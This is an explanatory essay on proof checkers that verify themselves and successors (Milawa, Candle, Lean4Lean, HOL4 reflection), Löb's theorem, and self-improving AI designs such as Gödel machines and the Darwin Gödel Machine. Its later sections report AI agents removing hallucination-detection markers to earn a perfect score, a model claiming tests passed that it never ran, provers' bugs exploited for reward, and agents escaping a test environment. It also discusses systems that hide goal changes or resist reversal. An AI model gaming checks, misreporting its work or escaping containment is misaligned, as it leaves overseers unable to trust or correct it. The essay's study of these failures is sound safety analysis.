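A prover can in principle prove that its own kernel accepts only proofs that follow the rules, because this is a fact about a program, like line 1 of the argument in the register puzzle. Gödel's theorem prevents it only from proving line 2, the reflection principle that whatever the rules prove is true.

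The third item is easy to overlook. Kernels like HOL Light's have at most a few thousand lines that matter for soundness, while the source code of the OCaml and Common Lisp systems that run such programs is 15 to 50 megabytes.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

Jared Davis's prover Milawa starts with a checker short enough for people to verify by reading it. Kookamara's *Milawa* calls this checker A. Once A has verified a more powerful checker B by accepting a proof about it, B takes over and verifies C in the same way, and so on. After ten such replacements, the last checker can rewrite expressions and carry out whole proof strategies in a single step.

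A proves that its own rules could also prove whatever B accepts (□<sub>B</sub>φ → □<sub>A</sub>φ). It doesn't prove that B's conclusions are true (□φ → φ), so this only resembles the endless self-approval that Löb's theorem forbids. Payor's bot avoids the Löbian obstacle in a similar way. No level needs a stronger theory than the one below, because the later checkers only reach the same theorems faster.

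An agent could improve itself in this way indefinitely if every improvement was a shortcut to conclusions it could already reach. It could not adopt a new axiom, and a fault in A would carry over to every later checker.

Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore verified the starting point separately, in HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700-line Lisp kernel follows it. They also built a runtime called Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never proves anything false.

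HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this proof, which needs no special axiom. The result does assume that a mathematical model of the processor is accurate, and it doesn't cover a 200-line C program that sets aside memory. Anyone who relies on the result must also trust HOL4.

### Higher-order logic within itself

HOL4 and HOL Light both use higher-order logic (HOL), so Gödel's theorem limits any attempt to verify one in the other. John Harrison took the first step in 2006 by describing HOL Light's logic and a simplified version of its kernel inside HOL Light. Myreen, Owens and Kumar, in *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, then produced verified versions of each of the kernel's functions. They still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and show that the programming language stops code outside the kernel from creating theorems.

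Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) built Candle, a working prover that is nearly a copy of HOL Light, and proved in HOL4 that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that the computer runs.

The extra assumption is needed to prove that the logic, HOL, is sound. That proof requires a definition of what HOL's sentences mean, and this line of work interprets them in a universe of sets. HOL4 cannot prove that a suitable universe exists, because it could then prove HOL consistent. The soundness proof therefore takes the axioms of set theory as a hypothesis. It shows that *if* some collection of objects behaves like sets, then what HOL proves is true of it. The proofs about source code and machine code don't need this assumption.

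### Termination in Coq and Lean

Coq and Lean use a different kind of logic, in which a proof is a program and checking it involves running computations. The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, used Coq to write and verify a proof checker for Coq. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that the checker's soundness proof assumes that all computations in Coq's logic terminate.

A checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computing both as far as they will go, so it might never finish if some computation ran forever. Assuming that every computation terminates rules this out, but it also implies consistency, because a proof of an absurdity, run to the end, would have to produce a kind of finished object that the logic gives no way to build. Therefore, if Coq is consistent, it cannot prove that all its computations terminate.

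When Carneiro wrote, the MetaCoq team also assumed that the part of Coq that checks whether recursive definitions are acceptable worked correctly. He notes that this part had caused soundness bugs. Gödel's theorem doesn't require anyone to assume that a particular piece of code works, so this gap came from unfinished engineering.

Lean4Lean is Mario Carneiro's proof checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. On a laptop processor, it checked all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, in about 59 minutes, while the official C++ kernel took 45. Carneiro could not assume that every check would finish, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand had shown that logics like Lean's allow a computation that never ends. His checker therefore allows at most 1,000 nested calls to its main functions and reports an error if it reaches that limit. The limit may make the checker fail on some correct proofs,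 but it was high enough for all of Mathlib.

The verification of Lean4Lean was far from complete in 2024. Carneiro had stated Lean's rules formally and proved some of their basic properties, but had not proved that the checker follows them. For the soundness of the logic, he relies on his 2019 thesis, which derives Lean's consistency from ZF with the axiom of choice plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by taking power sets of smaller sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If one exists, set theory is consistent, so a consistent set theory cannot prove that one exists.

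Carneiro also found that a lemma in the thesis about substituting one expression into another was wrong. He had to downgrade several theorems to conjectures, including the claim that every expression has essentially one type. Soundness can still be proved another way, but he needs some form of these conjectures to prove the checker correct, and the error has so far delayed the project more than Gödel's theorem has.

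### Reflection in HOL4

None of these projects set out to build an agent that approves successors, but Fallenstein and Kumar had that use in mind in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay.

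The implementation uses two copies of higher-order logic. "Outer HOL" is the logic HOL4 uses, and "inner HOL" is a description of the same logic written in HOL4. Given a sentence φ, the program constructs a model of inner HOL in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then the inner copy is true in the model, so φ is true.

This works for any sentence, true or false, that doesn't mention the type used for the model. Outer HOL can therefore prove "if inner HOL proves that 3 and 5 are the right numbers, then they are", which is the premise that the cautious parent lacked. To build the model, outer HOL has to assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Proofs in inner HOL may not use this assumption, so a parent that uses it can trust only a successor that doesn't.

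Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If its replacement mechanism stays fixed, as in Steinhardt's proposal, the designer needs reflection only once, from outside. If new versions may also change the mechanism, the system needs a form of reflection it can use repeatedly.

To get this, they count inaccessible cardinals. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessibles, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and all the versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof in HOL of

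for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

They prove that, given such a proof, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) holds for every t. Going from provable to true costs one inaccessible. Suppose the designer has checked the initial version v<sub>0</sub> apart from what it may install. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Safe(0, v<sub>0</sub>). *From the designer's check.*
2. If L(t + 1), then any version v that v<sub>0</sub> installs satisfies Safe(t, v). *From the installation rule and the reflection theorem.*
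3. If L(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, v<sub>0</sub>). *One update to v, and t safe ones after it.*
4. For every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v<sub>0</sub>). *From lines 1 and 3.*

Line 4 has the form that the installation rule requires. The system can therefore approve a copy of itself, or a different version that uses the same logic and the same kind of rule. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism. It resembles parametric polymorphism, but it also keeps a count of inaccessible cardinals, which drops by one with each update.

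The agent never gets rid of the condition L(t). To conclude that the file is safe for a million updates, the designer has to assume a million nested inaccessibles, and for unlimited updates she has to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that assuming that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinite size, exists would be more than enough, and that set theorists often make this assumption.

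That is a lot to assume for the sake of one file. The assumption is so strong partly because the method covers nearly every sentence of higher-order logic (HOL), and they say that even a single inaccessible cardinal is more than a model of HOL requires. A guarantee restricted to claims of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture could probably rest on a much weaker assumption, as Fallenstein's sound sequence of theories does.

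The most important unexpected difficulty in practice came from expressions that HOL allows to stand for many types at once, rather than from the set theory. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. MIRI announced toy agents that reason this way as its next goal, so the 2015 work implements the reasoning but not an agent that uses it.

### False theorems that passed

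A soundness bug is a fault in a kernel that lets someone prove a falsehood. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, gives the usual test for such a bug, which is whether the kernel certifies a proof of the proposition False.

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. In 2026, people and AI systems found several more in quick succession.

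Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat were already available.

The next bug was more serious. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check certain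 parameters in definitions of nested data types.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting an obviously meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The company's researchers had been testing GPT-5.6 on code review. This fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts substrings. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three further soundness issues, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the prover. An OpenAI agent used one of these issues to produce two different proofs of False.

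AI systems have also exploited such faults without being asked to look for them. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that suggests proof steps could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that removed four apparent solutions at one search budget and eight at another. Developers who reward a system whenever the prover reports success also reward it for finding bugs.

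Some faults come from code that users choose to trust. A Lean command called native_decide proves a statement by compiling and running a program, so the user has to trust the entire compiler too. Bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of False. Even a correct proof covers only the code it is about. In April 2026, a post on kirancodes.me described tests of a verified compression program that found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a way to crash the program's unverified file reader. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger the memory error.

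### How much a second checker helps

A user can guard against a faulty kernel by having a second kernel check the same proof. Lean's developers recommend a tool called *Comparator* for proofs that may be deceptive. It works on an exported copy of the proof and can run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Hulin's bug didn't affect users of Comparator.

Nanoda does not contain the Collatz bug, so it should have rejected the false disproof. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda accepted it too. According to Lean, Kumar had written the proof so that it also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Somebody else had reported the nanoda bug, and it had very recently been fixed, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the error.

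If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false proof in a million. This calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker doesn't choose false proofs at random. She can look for a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits both. Each additional checker gives her more work, but AI systems are making that work easier.

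Independence is also hard to achieve. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean to follow the C++ kernel closely, and most of the bugs and oddities he found in one were also in the other. That makes Lean4Lean useful for finding faults in the C++ kernel, but less useful as an independent check on it. *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. HOL Light's kernel is 400 lines, so there is less code that could contain a bug.

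The fame of the false theorems also helped, because people who see a refutation of the Collatz conjecture look for the trick. By contrast, a false proof that a new version of the pump's software respects its limits would look like thousands of true ones, and nobody would have a reason to doubt it.

### Faulty code and unproved soundness

The reported failures came from programming errors. None came from a discovery that the logic of Lean or HOL itself proves falsehoods. Programming errors are therefore a much larger reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted than the missing proof of soundness is.

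A self-proof would not have helped with any of these bugs. A proof that Lean's logic is sound does not rule out a missing check in the C++ code. Before the July fix, a determined user could have made Lean accept a proof of any statement, including its own soundness. Testing, independent checkers and proofs that the code follows the logic do help, and Gödel's theorem blocks none of these. Proofs about the code are best checked in another prover, since a faulty kernel might accept a false proof about itself.

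This comparison applies to logics that mathematicians have studied for decades. A theory that an AI system builds about drugs, hardware or people has no such record, and a false axiom in it may never produce a contradiction for a tester to find. The bugs people report are also the ones that are easy to recognise once found, because anyone can see that a proof of False is wrong.

Provers also have an easier task than the agents in the register puzzle. A kernel checks one finished proof at a time, and a person decides what to do with the result. If a prover's designers need to assume that its logic is sound, they can do so from outside, as the *Candle* and MetaCoq teams did. An agent that hands control to a successor must either make that assumption within its own reasoning or do without it.

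An agent can do harm even if its logic and its checker are both perfect, because a safety proof covers a mathematical model of a system, not the system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that the environment they escaped was a real system, not a mathematical model.

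## Whether self-improving AI would rely on proofs

The Löbian obstacle affects an AI system only if the system requires a proof before it changes itself or hands over to a successor. The best-known design of this kind, described in the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

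### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher keeps producing new programs paired with proofs, until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

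starting the new program now has higher utility than leaving the current code as it is.

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to show which option is better, not by how much. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine controls an agent whose goal is to avoid going hungry. It is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that the agent should change its plans and leave for the shops now, without first working out the best route.

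The machine also does not need to be certain about the world, because its axioms include the laws of probability and its utility is an expected value. A rewrite can therefore be provably useful in expectation and still turn out badly.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The proof is a few lines long. Leaving the code as it is lets the search continue, so the utility of that option already includes any better rewrites the search would find later. If waiting were better, the statement that the machine proved would be false.

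For that last step, the theorem needs axioms that are sound, not just consistent, including the axioms about the environment. For the hospital pump, they would have to describe correctly what the drug does to the patient. A machine with consistent but false axioms could prove that a useless rewrite is worth making, just as the agents that believed ZF was inconsistent could rely on a program that would never close the valve.

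"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem only compares a rewrite with continuing to run the current code. The theorem still holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so never rewrites itself, however bad its initial code is.

### What Schmidhuber conceded to Gödel

Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A realistic machine also misses those whose proofs it can't find in time. This doesn't trouble him, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That reply is unconvincing, since people constantly adopt changes they have tried out but cannot prove useful. He has a better answer to Rice's theorem, which is that the theorem applies to functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited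 number of events in its lifetime.

Löb's theorem causes a different problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they lead to are good. To show this for rewrites it hasn't found yet, the machine seems to need the reflection principle for its own axioms. It can more easily justify a change, like leaving for the shop, whose benefit doesn't depend on later proofs.

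Schmidhuber says that if the machine proves that a rewrite is useful, the proof automatically covers all the later rewrites that the first one leads to. That is true, but Löb's theorem is a reason to expect the machine to find few such proofs.

The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial method runs every possible proof-writing program, giving more time to the shorter ones. He proves that this takes only a constant factor longer than running the best program alone. But if the best program consists of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 10, the factor is about 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need over 3,000 years to run one step of that program.

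A language model can guess likely proofs instead, so the search may now be less of a problem than the axioms. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove how a change to a large neural network would affect users. Schmidhuber's paper reports no working machine, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says there was no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed don't require proofs, so they don't implement Schmidhuber's design.

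### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may seem certain to help an agent, but it may confuse the language model that has to use it. Their system therefore tries out each change.

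It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agents can rewrite the code around it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
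3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine could not have made either change without first proving that the temporary loss was worth it.

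After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

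The Polyglot results also show why test scores need careful interpretation. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. When a system picks the best of many agents using a small set of tasks, the winner's score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

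Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce one kind of hallucination. After a long session, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its results as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating tool use. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking program from them.

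One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, so the check had nothing to find. The model could still hallucinate. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, for example by deleting claims of tool use from the output when no tool had run. The researchers report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking program.

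A requirement for proofs would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the hallucination score could correctly prove that removing the markers would raise its utility. Schmidhuber's design lets the machine replace its utility function only if the old function favours the change, but here the function stays the same and is a poor measure of what the designers want. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which analyses systems that must pass a check before changing themselves, shows that a system's true performance can fall while it satisfies the proxy it optimises, even if its goals never change.

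### Capable AI without built-in self-reference

More recent systems have kept the tests and extended what agents can change. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates new agents. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model propose limited edits to its harness, the code and instructions around the model, and keeps only edits that don't lower its test results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system with a reported score of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, though with a different language model.

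In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers, including him, to expect self-reference to be the key to intelligence. Yet he says nobody had to build it into today's language models, which can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss everything else. He adds that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic and computer science showed what no proof system or algorithm can do.

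Aaronson is writing about what makes AI capable, not what would make it safe. His observation weakens one reason for working on the Löbian obstacle, the idea that researchers might have to understand self-trust before they could build advanced AI at all. But it doesn't show that an AI system can rewrite itself many times and keep its goals, which is the problem Yudkowsky's case for proofs addressed.

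### One chance in a million, a million times

Yudkowsky's argument was that small risks add up. With a million independent changes and one chance in a million of failure in each, the chance of no failure is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

which leaves his 63% chance of at least one. The number of changes needn't be so large. If the risk per change is one in a hundred, the chance of failure reaches 63% after only a hundred changes.

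The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure would be one in a million if failures always happened together, so that either every change was harmful or none was, and 100% if no two failures could happen in the same series. We can therefore infer very little about the risk of the whole series from the risk of each change alone.

In practice, many failures probably share a cause, because a flaw in a test that judges every change can let through many bad ones. The number of changes then matters less than whether the flaw exists and how soon the system finds it. The agent that removed the markers needed only two modifications. Proofs have the same weakness, since a bug in a proof checker can affect every proof it accepts, but they avoid the extra risk that a bad change passes a test by luck.

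The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a failure. If the designers catch and reverse 99% of harmful changes before they do damage, the chance that at least one of a million changes does damage falls from 63% to about 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes correction easier by keeping earlier agents in an archive, and the agents cannot change how the archive works. Researchers noticed the missing markers when they examined what the agent had done.

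But designers cannot count on catching and reversing the most serious failures. A system with corrupted goals may hide the change or resist having it reversed, and restoring old code doesn't undo what the system has already done. A bad change also does more damage than a single wrong dose, because a fault in how the pump's planner makes decisions can affect every later dose and rewrite.

The argument therefore gives a good reason to demand much stronger evidence from a system that will change itself many times, but it doesn't show that the evidence has to be a proof.

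### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

One way to keep small risks from adding up is to make the test stricter each time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, start with a limit on the total risk, say 5%, for the system's whole lifetime. The first proposed change may use 2.5% of it, the second about 0.83%, the third about 0.42%, and the kth

5% / (k(k + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the system proposes. For each proposal, a statistical test compares the new version with the current one on fresh examples. If the new version is no better, its chance of passing must be at most that proposal's share of the budget. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%. This holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never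 more than the sum of their chances.

Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose a change raises the system's score by one percentage point, and the test should accept it with 90% probability. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 236,000 examples are enough for the first proposal and about 995,000 for the millionth. But they also prove that if the evidence for any single change can't exceed a fixed strength, the system will accept only finitely many changes, because the budget runs down much like the levels in a chain of theories.

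The error budget had mixed results in their experiments. In one, a program repeatedly adjusted how it solved 36 numerical problems. When it adopted any change that did better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed almost nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also accepted no such changes and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

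In simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the stricter tests also rejected more good changes.

They also tried the method on an image classifier. The first change raised its accuracy on separate test images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the gate accepted it. The second seemed to add 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the gate rejected it. The procedure worked for these two changes, but this test doesn't show whether it would work for a million.

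*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar budget to language-model agents. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, its methods raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one model and from 24 to 28 with another. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the gains.

A statistical guarantee also covers only what the test measures. Wu and colleagues note that theirs doesn't limit the risk of rare catastrophes. A new version of the pump's software might improve the average patient's treatment and pass a test of average results, yet kill one patient in 100,000. To be 95% confident from trials alone that a fatal error happens less than once in a million uses, the designers would need about three million independent trials without one. Even then, the risk per change could still be as high as the one that worried Yudkowsky, and the result would apply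 only to patients like those in the trials.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a result by Wang and colleagues on the limits of learning in systems that learn from examples and modify themselves. Such a system keeps certain general guarantees that good results on the examples will carry over to new cases if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models it can turn itself into. Without that limit, it loses those guarantees, even if every change looks good on the examples it has seen.

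### The judge has to stay outside

Systems that rely on tests avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they still need a trusted way to evaluate changes. In Wu and colleagues' design, the changes cannot alter the tests, the data or the record of how much of the error budget remains. Changing any of these requires a separate justification, because passing the old test doesn't show that a new test is reliable. This is the fixed verifier with statistics in place of proofs, and it has the same drawback that the system cannot freely improve the part that evaluates it.

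Researchers building self-improving agents have reached similar conclusions from practice. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, monitored the changes and recorded where each agent came from. *Self-Harness* recommends changes that people can record, test and reverse, and says that higher-stakes changes need more than a check that test scores haven't fallen. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluator, audit logs and permission limits where the system can't modify them.

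A separate judge helps less if it is too similar to what it judges. Suppose one proposed change in a hundred has a hidden fault. A judge that independently catches 90% of such faults lets through one faulty change for every thousand proposed. But if the judge is a copy of the model that proposed the change, it may overlook the same faults and let all of them through. Löb's theorem isn't involved here, but the problem resembles the one with a self-proof, because in both cases the approval relies on the reasoning that is in doubt and so adds little.

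Tests also leave open the question Fallenstein and Soares raised about successors more capable than their makers. Passing a set of programming tasks is evidence about similar tasks, but a successor may later do work that no existing test covers and that its maker cannot evaluate. Someone who approves it anyway is assuming that its good results will continue in untried situations, which more results from the same tests cannot establish.

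Proofs could still play a smaller role in such systems. Like the safety module that protected the puppy, a checker could require a proof that each change leaves the evaluator and the system's permissions unchanged. This would have stopped the agent from removing the markers if the code that added them had counted as part of the evaluator, but it would not have shown the researchers whether the evaluator measured the right thing.
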